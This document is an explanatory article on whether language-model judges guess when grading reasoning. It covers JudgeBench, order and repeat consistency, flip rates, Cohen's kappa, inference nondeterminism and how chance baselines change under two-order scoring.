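# Whether language-model judges guess when they evaluate reasoning

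## How language models judge answers and how their reliability is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that scores an answer to a question or picks the better of two answers, usually written by other language models. Developers turned to these judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and many questions people ask chatbots have no answer key that a simple program could use. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early systematic test of LLM judges. With ties left out, GPT-4's choices matched those of human experts 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts matched one another (81%).

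Most of those comparisons were matters of preference. Telling a correct solution from an incorrect one on a hard problem is a different task, and some researchers think that judges guess when they do it. Guessing here means giving a verdict that carries no information about which answer is correct, such as by tossing a coin or always naming the first answer. One rival explanation is that judges follow cues other than correctness, such as length or position. Another is that a judge can grade only what it could have solved itself. Deciding between these views takes several different measurements, which researchers do not always distinguish.

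### Formats and uses

In pairwise judging, the model receives a question and two answers. The standard prompt from Zheng and colleagues tells it to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and ignore the order and length of the answers. The model writes a short explanation and ends with a code for A, B or a tie. In pointwise judging, it receives one answer and scores it, typically from 1 to 10. Either prompt can include a reference solution, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for factual questions where the judge's knowledge may be unreliable. For maths, Zheng and colleagues also wrote a version that tells the judge to solve the problem before comparing the answers.

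Pairwise judging requires many comparisons as the number of models grows, since ten models make 45 pairs. Pointwise scoring requires fewer judgments, but its scores are coarse. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the effect of that coarseness on best-of-n selection, where a system samples several answers to one prompt and a judge keeps the best. Across 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each, pointwise scores tied in 67% of comparisons, and the judge captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random selection. In a separate test with two candidates, switching from pointwise to pairwise judging raised that share from 21% to 61%.

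Public leaderboards are another large use of judges. On Arena-Hard, for example, a judge compares each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model, and the win rate sets the ranking. Judges also supply training signals. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists learning from AI feedback among the applications of pairwise judging. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pointwise scoring as a way to grade student work and as part of reward modelling, where the scores of a model's answers are used to train it. Scattered errors may cancel out on a leaderboard, which averages over hundreds of verdicts, but best-of-n selection acts on each verdict by itself.

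### The test sets

Four collections of test items come up again and again in research on judges:

- SummaC asks whether a summary is factually consistent with its source article, yes or no.
- SummEval asks for ratings of a summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.
- MT-Bench covers general chat, with 80 two-turn questions spread evenly over eight categories, from writing and roleplay to maths and coding.
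- JudgeBench consists of hard problems with checkable answers, each paired with one correct and one incorrect response.

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match a known correct label, and JudgeBench has such labels. MT-Bench has human preferences instead, so a verdict counts as "correct" there if it matches what people preferred, even on maths questions.

### One pair of answers, four judges

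Zheng and colleagues use the example of counting the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The inequality holds for x between −15 and 5, so the integers run from −14 to 4, and there are 19 of them. A short answer might give only the number 19, while a longer one might work carefully through both cases, reach the right range and then miscount the integers in it as 20.

A tester puts the pair into the judge prompt with the short answer first, records the verdict, and runs the identical prompt again. Then the tester swaps the two answers and runs the new prompt twice. The tester tracks which answer wins rather than its letter, so "A" before the swap and "B" after it count as the same preference. Four imaginary judges might respond like this.

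| Judge | Short first, run 1 | Short first, run 2 | Long first, run 1 | Long first, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks whichever comes first | short | short | long | long |
| Picks the longer answer | long | long | long | long |
| Solves the problem | short | short | short | short |
| Tosses a coin | short | long | long | short |

Repeat consistency, sometimes called test-retest reliability or self-reliability, is how often a judge reaches the same verdict when given the same prompt again. Order consistency is how often it prefers the same answer after the two answers switch positions. A judge that always picks the first answer has perfect repeat consistency and no order consistency. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent on both measures, but it is wrong whenever the shorter answer is better.

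A judge can also be accurate without being consistent. A benchmark that ran this pair only once, with the short answer first, would mark three of the four judges correct, including the one that tosses a coin. Two-order scoring guards against this because the tester runs both orders and gives credit only if the combined verdict is right. Zheng and colleagues use a similar rule, counting a win only when the same answer wins in both orders and otherwise calling a tie.

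Another measure is agreement between judges, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. If the longer of two answers is wrong, two judges that always choose the longer answer will agree every time and both be wrong, while either of them will always disagree with a judge that solves the problem correctly, even though all three are perfectly consistent. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compared four recent models on a common set of safety judgments and found agreement ranging from 63%, between GPT-5.4-mini and a Gemini Flash model, to 87.5%, between GPT-5.4-mini and a Claude Haiku model.

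Some language-model judges give the same verdict each time a prompt is repeated but may change it when the order of the answers is swapped. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran four small open-weight models on 100 JudgeBench pairs. Repeating the same prompt changed no verdicts, but swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 of the 100, depending on the model.

### What "consistency" and "flip rate" refer to

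"Consistency" can mean different things in different papers. Zheng and colleagues report a consistency of 65% for GPT-4, which refers to order consistency on pairs of very similar answers that they sampled from one model. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) studies inconsistency between identical runs.

"Flip rate" is worse, because it has three meanings:

- The order flip rate is the share of pairs on which the preferred answer changes after a swap. Shaik and colleagues use the term this way.
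- The repeat disagreement rate is the probability that two runs of the identical prompt give different verdicts. This is the flip rate of Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, who also counts a change from a win to a tie.
- The share of runs outside the majority is the flip rate of Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*.

The last two measures both describe repeated runs but give different numbers for the same data. Suppose a judge sees our pair of answers ten times and picks the short answer eight times and the long one twice. Two of the ten runs fall outside the majority, so Yagubyan's measure gives 20%. Ten runs make 45 pairs of runs, and the verdicts differ in 8 × 2 = 16 of them, so Ayyagari's measure gives 36%.

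Yagubyan's main result is a mean flip rate of 13.6% over 29 tasks with 50 runs each. Because the experiment shuffled the order of the two answers from run to run, part of that rate may come from position effects, which a repeat of the identical prompt would not show. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* uses "flip" even more broadly, to include a verdict that changes when someone rewords the judge's instructions without changing their meaning.

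### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement flatters judges, because two judges who ignored the answers completely would still coincide on some items. Cohen's kappa subtracts that part:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept its totals of A, B and tie verdicts but assigned them to items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

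Yagubyan's two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, make a convenient example. Their majority verdicts agreed on 22 of 29 questions, or 75.9%. The totals that fit the paper's figures are 21 A and 8 B for one judge, and 17 A, 9 B and 3 ties for the other. The chance that both say A is then 21/29 × 17/29, about 0.424, and the chance that both say B is 8/29 × 9/29, about 0.086. The first judge never declares a tie, so ties add nothing. Expected agreement comes to 0.510, and

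κ = (0.759 − 0.510) / (1 − 0.510) ≈ 0.51.

A kappa of 0.51 means that the observed agreement covers about half of the gap between chance and perfect agreement, which is much less impressive than 76% raw agreement. (Kappa and expected agreement both round to 0.51 by coincidence.)

Correcting for chance agreement matters more when one label is much more common than the others. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe two raters who each choose the same one of two labels 95% of the time. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of items. An observed agreement of 90% sounds excellent but is slightly below chance.

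Kappa can also measure a judge's agreement with an answer key, with the key as the second rater. This use fits the definition of guessing rather well, because a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores about zero, whether it picks at random or always picks A. If the correct answer is in each of the two positions half the time and the judge must choose one, the agreement expected by chance is 50%, so an accuracy of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5.

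Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction, but it can handle missing verdicts and any number of raters, or any number of runs by one judge. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that a 4 against a 5 counts less than a 1 against a 5, which suits the SummEval scales. Haldar and Hockenmaier treat about 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compute alpha across repeated runs of the same judge. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, reached a near-perfect 0.992 on MT-Bench, while its order flip rate on the same benchmark was 19%. A high alpha across runs shows that a judge's verdicts are repeatable, but does not by itself show that they are correct.

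### Why the same prompt can give different verdicts

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1, the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Because a judge typically writes its explanation before its verdict, an early difference in wording can change the reasoning that follows and which answer the judge picks.

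Lowering the temperature removes much of the variation. When Yagubyan lowered it from 1 to 0, the mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The votes on one question still split evenly at temperature 0. Yagubyan suspects the serving software caused this. If these runs still shuffled the order of the answers, that could also have contributed, because a judge that always chose the first answer would split its votes evenly without any randomness of its own.

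The serving software can nonetheless make a model's results vary. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on traffic, can change the order of additions inside the model. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities on a busy server and a quiet one, even though the model's own calculation involves no randomness.

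Differences in the last digits of token scores usually don't change a model's output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they matter when the two leading tokens have nearly equal scores, because rounding can then decide which ranks first. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports one instance, in which a fixed prompt was run through the model Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, first alone and then in batches of several sizes. The output departed from the original at the 58th token in a batch of eight identical prompts, but not in batches of 32 or 128. Because the experiment used only one prompt, it shows that the effect exists but not how often it occurs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy outputs also varied with the type and number of graphics processors, and that calculating in higher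 precision almost eliminated the variation.

Ayyagari offers the most direct measurements for judges in commercial service. Four models on Google's cloud platform, each held to one version and set to temperature 0, judged the same items ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a repeat disagreement rate of 0.13% on Arena-Hard, and the highest rate for any judge in the study was 9.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.9%, but on the items where its verdict ever changed, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These disagreements did not change which models beat the baseline when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge. The study did not isolate the cause of the disagreements, and stored responses may have hidden some of the variation.

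The local runs by Shaik and colleagues also used greedy decoding, but on the researchers' own machines with fixed settings, and no verdict changed on repetition. Their models were smaller and different, so the contrast is only suggestive. It does fit the numerical account, and it means that a repeat consistency figure applies to a particular combination of model, temperature and servers.

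## The case for guessing: accuracy near chance on hard problems

The best-known evidence that LLM judges guess comes from *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024). Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, pairs of answers to hard questions, one right and one wrong, and asked which was better. GPT-4o chose correctly on 50.86% of the pairs. They described GPT-4o and many other strong models as "performing just slightly better than random guessing".

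Random guessing gets half of two-way choices right. But JudgeBench shows each pair in both orders and scores the two verdicts together, and a judge that guesses independently in each order does much worse under that rule. A score of 50.86% could therefore be very bad or fairly good, depending on how the judge reached its verdicts.

### How Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench

Earlier tests of judges, including MT-Bench, mostly checked whether a judge agreed with people. Tan and colleagues argue that people grade answers poorly as questions get harder, because they favour the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. They think a judge should check first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and then whether it is well written. For example, if someone asks for the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" is better than the true statement "1+1=2",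 because it at least attempts the question.

They therefore wanted pairs in which one answer was right, the other was wrong, and little else separated the two. They built them like this:

1. They took questions with known answers from three existing collections: MMLU-Pro (college-level exam questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options each), LiveBench (logic puzzles and competition maths) and LiveCodeBench (problems from programming contests).
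2. GPT-4o answered each question several times. For MMLU-Pro, it wrote 7,000 answers to 1,400 questions, or five each.
3. A program checked every answer against the key. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checked it again, and the team threw out answers on which the two checks disagreed.
4. The team dropped every question that GPT-4o had always got right or always got wrong.
5. For the questions that remained, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one.

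The double check in step 3 removed answers that were wrong only in their formatting. For example, the multiple-choice prompt asked GPT-4o to write its chosen letter five times, and it once wrote "IIIIi" instead of "IIIII". The letter was right, but the program could not read it. If such an answer had gone into the benchmark as the "incorrect" one, a judge could have spotted it by the typo.

Of the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, 347 had both right and wrong answers, and the team drew 11 of these at random from each discipline. The final set has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

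One model wrote both answers in each pair, so they share a style and a judge cannot favour one for being its own. The answers are also close in length, averaging 562 tokens when correct and 561 when incorrect, so a judge that always prefers the longer one gains little accuracy.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the method. Step 4 keeps exactly the questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently, so GPT-4o as a judge has to grade answers to questions it struggles with itself (Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar trouble with pairs made from its own answers). They chose these questions on purpose because they expected that a model that cannot solve a question reliably would also struggle to recognise the right answer. GPT-4o's score is therefore a poor estimate of how well it judges hard problems in general, and is closer to an estimate of how well it judges problems it answers inconsistently.

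### What the judges of 2024 scored

Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o with two prompts. The plain one, which they call "vanilla", requires a reply of "Output (a)" or "Output (b)" and forbids explanations and ties. The other, from the Arena-Hard leaderboard described earlier, instructs the judge to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it, and then pick one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", with a tie in the middle.

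The table gives the percentage of pairs each judge got right under two-order scoring, with scores for the four categories rounded to the nearest whole number. The last three judges are fine-tuned, meaning they had extra training for judging. The others used the Arena-Hard prompt except where the table lists the plain one.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
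| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44 | 48 | 66 | 62 | 50.86 |
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | 51 | 54 | 75 | 60 | 56.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62 | 66 | 66 | 64 | 64.29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56 | 54 | 70 | 50 | 56.86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49 | 43 | 64 | 26 | 47.14 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 35 | 35 | 34 | 21 | 33.14 |
| Skywork critic, 8B | 51 | 54 | 73 | 33 | 53.43 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 38 | 26 | 36 | 43 | 34.86 |
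| JudgeLM, 7B | 23 | 30 | 32 | 12 | 25.14 |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and have long since been replaced. Even at the time, models trained to reason at length before answering did better. Among the ten fine-tuned judges, only the two from the company Skywork scored above 50%. The other eight scored between 13% and 40%, which Tan and colleagues call significantly below the random baseline.

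JudgeBench is hard for these models, and the strict scoring rule only partly explains their low scores. Tan and colleagues applied the same rule and the Arena-Hard prompt to older test sets, and GPT-4o scored 79.5% on MT-Bench, compared with 56.6% on JudgeBench. Claude 3 Haiku scored 69.0% on MT-Bench and 33.1% on JudgeBench.

The overall figure of 50.86% averages over very different scores, though. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o got 66% of the maths pairs right but only 44% of the knowledge pairs, which are the largest category. Without the knowledge pairs, its score rises to 56% with the plain prompt and 61% with the Arena-Hard prompt. In maths, it got 42 of 56 pairs right with the Arena-Hard prompt. A fair coin tossed 56 times would come up heads at least 42 times less than once in a thousand tries, so even by the 50% standard GPT-4o was not guessing about maths.

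The plain prompt is also a strange way to test reasoning, because the judge must give an immediate verdict on two long solutions to a contest problem, with no room to check either. A person might well guess under the same conditions.

Small differences near 50% deserve little weight, because with 350 pairs, chance in which questions were selected can easily move a score by five points either way. When the team enlarged the knowledge category from 154 pairs to 770, GPT-4o's score fell from 50.65% to 46.49%, although the six models they tested kept the same ranking.

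### What a guesser would score

Tan and colleagues apply the word "guessing" to single pairs of answers as well as to overall scores. If a judge prefers one answer at first and the other after their order is swapped, or calls a tie both times, they mark the pair as wrong because the judge is "either guessing or unable to reliably distinguish between responses". They compare overall scores with a chance level of 50%, which they mark with a line labeled "Random Guess" in the charts of the 2025 conference version.

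Those two uses of the word are inconsistent. A rule that fails a judge for contradicting itself also lowers guessers' scores, so most guessers should score below 50%. How far below depends on how they guess. The derivation that follows uses only Tan and colleagues' scoring rule, though it comes from neither their paper nor a later one.

Take a judge with no information about which answer is correct, and suppose for now that it cannot call a tie.

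- If it always names the first answer, its two verdicts conflict on every pair, and it scores 0%.
- If it tosses a fresh coin for each order, it has to be right twice. The chance of that is ½ × ½, so it scores 25%.
- If it has a fixed but arbitrary preference for one answer, the swap changes nothing. It picks the same answer both times and is right on half the pairs, so it scores 50%. A judge that always picked the longer answer would do this if length had nothing to do with correctness.

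A single formula covers all of these cases. When a guesser settles on the same answer in both orders, that answer is as likely to be wrong as right. Its expected score is therefore half the share of pairs on which it settles:

chance level = (1 − order flip rate) / 2

The order flip rates of the judges in the list are 100%, 50% and 0%, which give scores of 0%, 25% and 50%, as before. So the highest score a guesser can expect is 50%. A judge that scores well above 50% is not guessing in any of these ways, but the score alone is not enough to tell whether a judge at 50% or below is guessing.

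A judge's verdicts can resemble coin tosses without being random. In the swap test by Shaik and colleagues, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed the most verdicts, 47 out of 100, which is close to the 50 expected from separate coin tosses. Its verdict in one order barely predicted its verdict in the other, yet within each order the verdict was perfectly repeatable.

Ties change the expected score from guessing because JudgeBench counts one right verdict plus one tie as correct. If a guesser is equally likely to pick the right answer, pick the wrong answer or call a tie, its two verdicts can combine in nine equally likely ways. Three of these count as correct (right twice, right then tie, tie then right), for an expected score of 33%. If the guesser instead calls a tie with probability t and otherwise tosses a coin, its expected score is (1 − t)(1 + 3t)/4. This reaches its maximum of one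 third at t = 1/3, then falls to zero for a judge that always calls a tie.

In Tan and colleagues' appendix, Mistral-7B, a small open model, almost always named the first answer when given the plain prompt. It did so in 624 of 700 judgments and scored 7.43%. With the Arena-Hard prompt, it called a tie in 618 of 700 judgments and scored 6.57%. Mistral-7B was mostly not choosing between the answers, so its scores, though far below a 50% baseline, don't show that it favored wrong answers.

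### How later papers handle the chance level

Running both orders has since become common. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes it as standard practice and calls the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders "consistent accuracy". Researchers have been slower to adjust the baseline.

Two papers bear on guessing less directly, by considering how consistent a judge would be by chance. *mimeo* (2026) warns that agreement between the two orders cannot be compared with 50% when a judge may call a tie, because the agreement expected by chance depends on how often the judge uses each verdict. In *PriorProof* (2026), a study of how novel the techniques in formal proofs are, raters made each of 12 choices three times. The paper's baseline is 3 of the 12, because someone choosing at random between two options would, on average, give the same answer all three times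 on a quarter of the choices. It also notes that this check cannot distinguish a random rater from one who always picks the same position.

A judge that always answers "A" scores exactly 50% in *JudgeSense* (2026), but 0% under JudgeBench's rule, as derived above. The scores differ because *JudgeSense* counts each order as a separate item, so the judge gets credit whenever the correct answer comes first.

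For some judges, 50% is the right baseline on JudgeBench too. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a score of 47.5%, with a margin of error from 42.6% to 51.8%, for a judge that measures similarity between texts, and concludes that its verdicts carry no detectable signal. That conclusion is sound if the similarity scores do not depend on the order of the answers, but it would not hold for a judge whose verdicts often changed when the answers were swapped. *VERA* (2026) still uses the 2024 scores as reference points, listing its own two-order results beside GPT-4o's 56.57% and the Skywork critic's 53.43%.

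*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper on training judges, shows the effect of the scoring rule most clearly because it reports accuracy in each order separately. On PPE Correctness, another large set of pairs with checkable answers, the comparison model Llama 3.1 8B was right on 54.7% of pairs in one order and 54.1% in the other, but on only 30.2% in both.

Under the same two-order rule, Llama 3.1 8B scores 32.3% on JudgeBench and 30.2% on PPE Correctness, so JudgeBench was, if anything, slightly easier for this model. JudgeBench looks much harder in the main results because they follow each benchmark's custom, reporting two-order accuracy for JudgeBench and single-order accuracy for PPE Correctness. The model's single-order score on PPE Correctness is 54.7%.

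On JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 8B judged 67.4% of pairs correctly with the responses in one order and 42.3% with the order reversed. A test that used only one order could have produced either number. The average is 54.9%, so the model was right somewhat more often than wrong, but its two-order score was 32.3%, far below the supposed chance level.

Whitehouse and colleagues also had the model score each answer separately, so the order of the answers could not affect the scores. The model scored the correct answer higher on 46.3% of pairs, scored the two equally on 26.9%, and scored the wrong answer higher on the remaining 26.8%. The 46.3% is also below 50%, even though the model preferred the correct answer about 1.7 times as often as the wrong one.

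### How much GPT-4o knew

Suppose that GPT-4o recognised the right answer on some share k of the JudgeBench pairs, whichever order they came in, and guessed on the rest. If c is the chance level for its kind of guessing, then

score = k + (1 − k) × c, which gives k = (score − c) / (1 − c).

With the plain prompt, which allows no ties, the score was 0.5086. Let k be the share of pairs for which GPT-4o knew the better answer, and c the chance that it was scored correct on a pair when it did not know. If it guessed at random in each order when it did not know, c is 0.25 and k is 0.2586/0.75, or about 34%. If it had a fixed preference for one answer in both orders, c is 0.5 and k is 0.0086/0.5, or about 2%. If it chose whichever answer came first, c is 0 and k equals the score, about 51%.

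The same headline result therefore fits both a judge that can work out almost none of the answers and one that can work out half of them. These two judges would differ in their order flip rate and in their average accuracy over single presentations, so either measure can distinguish them. When a judge changes its verdict after the order is swapped, it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its average accuracy equals its two-order score plus half its order flip rate.

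| What GPT-4o does when it does not know | Share of pairs it knows | Predicted order flip rate | Predicted average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to a fixed, arbitrary preference | 2% | 0% | 51% |
| Tosses a coin for each order | 34% | 33% | 67% |
| Names the first answer | 51% | 49% | 75% |

Tan and colleagues published order flip rates for the fine-tuned judges but not for GPT-4o. The nearest substitute is a later test in which Norman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each of the same 350 pairs once. It was right on 66.7% of them, which is almost exactly what the coin-tossing account predicts and well above the 51% that fixed preferences would produce.

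The match is not proof, because Norman and colleagues used a different prompt, which can change a judge's accuracy. They also showed each pair in only one order, so a bias towards one position could have raised or lowered the result, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o's bias was modest on MT-Bench, where the share of times it picked the first position differed from 50% by about 4.5 percentage points.

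The same kind of check works for GPT-4o-mini, for which they did measure an order flip rate. Its accuracy was 67.6% and its order flip rate was 38.0%, which imply a two-order score of about 48.6% (67.6 minus half of 38.0). Tan and colleagues had measured 50.0% with the Arena-Hard prompt. The two teams therefore got compatible results with different prompts, although the 50.0% score looks like chance and the 67.6% accuracy looks well above it.

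The quantity k measures how far the verdicts as a whole rise above chance, much as kappa does, and Norman and colleagues' kappa for GPT-4o on these pairs was 0.31. It is not a literal count of the questions GPT-4o understood, because the calculation sorts pairs into known and unknown, and real judges may partly understand many pairs. A judge that was never certain but had a 71% chance of being right at every presentation, independently in each order, would also score about 51%, since 0.713 × 0.713 is 0.508, and it would plainly not be guessing.

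Repeated runs on easier problems also provide evidence against purely random judging. Yagubyan compares GPT-4o-mini's flip rate of 13.3% with the 50% expected of a random judge and concludes that the judges were clearly not random overall. However, the rate reached 46% on one question, and a low rate does not rule out guessing, because a judge that guessed from a fixed preference would never change its answer.

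### A judge whose verdicts can be taken apart

For Skywork's 8B critic, there is no need to borrow figures from another study. It never called a tie or gave an unusable reply, and Tan and colleagues report both its score and how often its two verdicts conflicted. Its 350 pairs divide as follows:

- right in both orders: 187 pairs (53.43%)
- conflicting verdicts: 66 pairs (18.86%)
- wrong in both orders: 97 pairs (27.71%)

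This judge settled on an answer for only 284 pairs, so a guesser with the same order flip rate would be expected to get 142 right, or 40.6% of the total. The judge got 187 right, which is more than five standard deviations higher and far too many to be luck. Comparing it with a 50% baseline instead makes it look only slightly better than a guesser.

Its average accuracy per presentation is 62.9% (53.43% plus half of 18.86%). A user who resolved every conflict with a coin toss would get the same accuracy.

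That number changes how to read another of Tan and colleagues' findings, that reward models generally outperform LLM judges. Reward models, which are common in training, give each answer its own numerical score. Skywork makes one from Llama 3.1 8B, the same base model as the critic, and it scored 62.29%. Because it scores each answer separately, swapping the answers cannot change which one it prefers, and its chance level really is 50%. The two Skywork models are level per presentation, and the apparent nine-point gap between them comes from the scoring rule.

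The critic's conflicting verdicts look like coin tosses, split almost evenly between the two positions. The critic gave 346 "first" verdicts in total. Of these, 284 came from the pairs on which it chose the same answer in both orders, since that answer appeared first once in each pair. The other 62 must come from 31 pairs on which it chose the first position both times. On the remaining 35 pairs, it chose the second position both times.

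Skywork's 70B critic had almost the same order flip rate, 18.29%, but a different pattern. By the same arithmetic, it chose the first answer both times on 52 pairs and the second answer both times on only 12, so its inconsistency came mostly from a bias toward the first answer.

The scores of the fine-tuned judges that Tan and colleagues place below the random baseline are harder to interpret, because these judges also produced ties and unusable replies. Tan and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to those failures and partly to inconsistency. PandaLM called a tie in 479 of its 700 judgments. JudgeLM could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so the team had to cut off the beginnings of long answers. Its 7B version gave conflicting judgments on 59.71% of pairs.

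Still, at least one of these judges did better than chance. The 8x7B version of Prometheus 2 judged 141 pairs correctly (40.29%) and was inconsistent on another 40.00%. That leaves 69 pairs where it apparently preferred the wrong answer, about half as many as it got right. The exact count is uncertain because 41 of its verdicts were unusable, but it is at most 110.

A mixture of knowledge and random guessing does not fully explain the Skywork 8B critic's results either. Two random guesses disagree half the time, so if guessing caused the critic's 66 conflicts, it must have guessed on about 132 pairs. Its two guesses would have agreed on the other 66 pairs and been wrong both times on about 33 of them, but the critic was wrong both times on 97 pairs.

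So on roughly 64 pairs, nearly one in five, the judge picked the wrong answer in both orders for some reason other than random choice. Its choices may have been consistent but arbitrary. In that case it should also have picked the right answer by luck on about 64 pairs, which leaves about 90 that it got right without luck. Or something in those particular wrong answers may have misled it, with no similar number of lucky right answers, and then it could have got as many as 154 right without luck. The score and the order flip rate would be the same in either case.

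## The case for guessing: verdicts less stable on reasoning than on other tasks

The other main argument that LLM judges guess is that their verdicts are unstable. A judge that has found the mistake in one of two answers should find it again when someone reruns the prompt or swaps the order of the answers. If the judge can't tell which answer is right, random variation in sampling or a change in order can easily change its verdict. If judges guess mostly on reasoning problems, their verdicts should change more often there than on summaries or everyday chat.

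In the largest comparison so far, judges' verdicts were, on average, less stable on reasoning than on other tasks. But the strongest judges were more stable on reasoning, and a smaller study found the most stable verdicts on the hardest reasoning questions.

### From chat to hard problems

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They measured accuracy using one verdict per item from each judge on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer). They measured stability by having a smaller group judge the MT-Bench and JudgeBench pairs in both orders, with three to five runs per item. They count 16 judges in this group, but their full results list 17.

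The median order flip rate rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench, and mean test-retest reliability fell from 0.943 to 0.911. The table gives percentages for nine of the judges.

| Judge | Order flips, MT-Bench | Order flips, JudgeBench | Repeat disagreement, JudgeBench | Errors, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9 | 36.7 | 2.1 | 35.5 |
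| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7 | 25.3 | 10.8 | 33.6 |
| GLM-5 | 9.6 | 22.7 | 16.0 | 19.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 9.4 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 18.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had the steepest rise in order flip rate, from 0.077 to 0.253. The rate rose by at least half for ten of the 17 judges (Norman and colleagues say seven of 16, but their figures give ten). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more stable on JudgeBench, as were GPT-5.4 and Minimax M2.7 by smaller margins.

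The more stable judges were generally also more accurate. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest order flip rates on JudgeBench and were the least accurate of the 17 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro (accuracy 0.964) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.956) were the most accurate and the most stable. GPT-4o (0.667) was not in the stability group.

Part of this link is arithmetic. When a judge's verdict flips with the order of the answers, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so the flip rate cannot exceed twice the average error rate. Claude Opus 4.6, which was wrong 4.4% of the time, could flip on at most about 9% of JudgeBench pairs. On MT-Bench its verdicts differed from people's preferences on 15% of items, which allowed a much higher flip rate. A judge that can find the right answer may therefore give steadier verdicts on hard problems than on matters of taste.

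Norman and colleagues label their test-retest figures Krippendorff's alpha, but the figures behave like plain agreement between runs. When one of three runs differs from the other two, a third of the runs fall outside the majority, but two thirds of the pairs disagree. The published figures for the judges with three runs show almost exactly that two-to-one ratio, which a chance-corrected score would not. The table therefore lists the test-retest figures as raw agreement. On that reading, the mean rate of disagreement between repeat runs rose from 5.7% on MT-Bench to 8.9% on JudgeBench. With two equally common verdicts, 8.9% disagreement would give a true alpha of about 0.82.

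Order flips rose more than repeat disagreement did, so much of the extra instability on JudgeBench comes from sensitivity to position. The most extreme case was Qwen 3 8B, whose verdict changed on 2.1% of reruns but 36.7% of swaps. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, swapping the answers changed the verdict no more often than rerunning the prompt.

### What the test conditions leave open

Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0, so their repeat figures leave out the random sampling that higher temperatures add.

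They also switched off or restricted built-in reasoning, the long working that some models do before they answer, to keep the judges comparable and to stop the reasoning from using up the space for the verdict. They name seven affected models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, and say their results do not describe those models with reasoning on. They limited Gemini 3.1 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning, about a short paragraph, and it still got 96% of its JudgeBench verdicts right.

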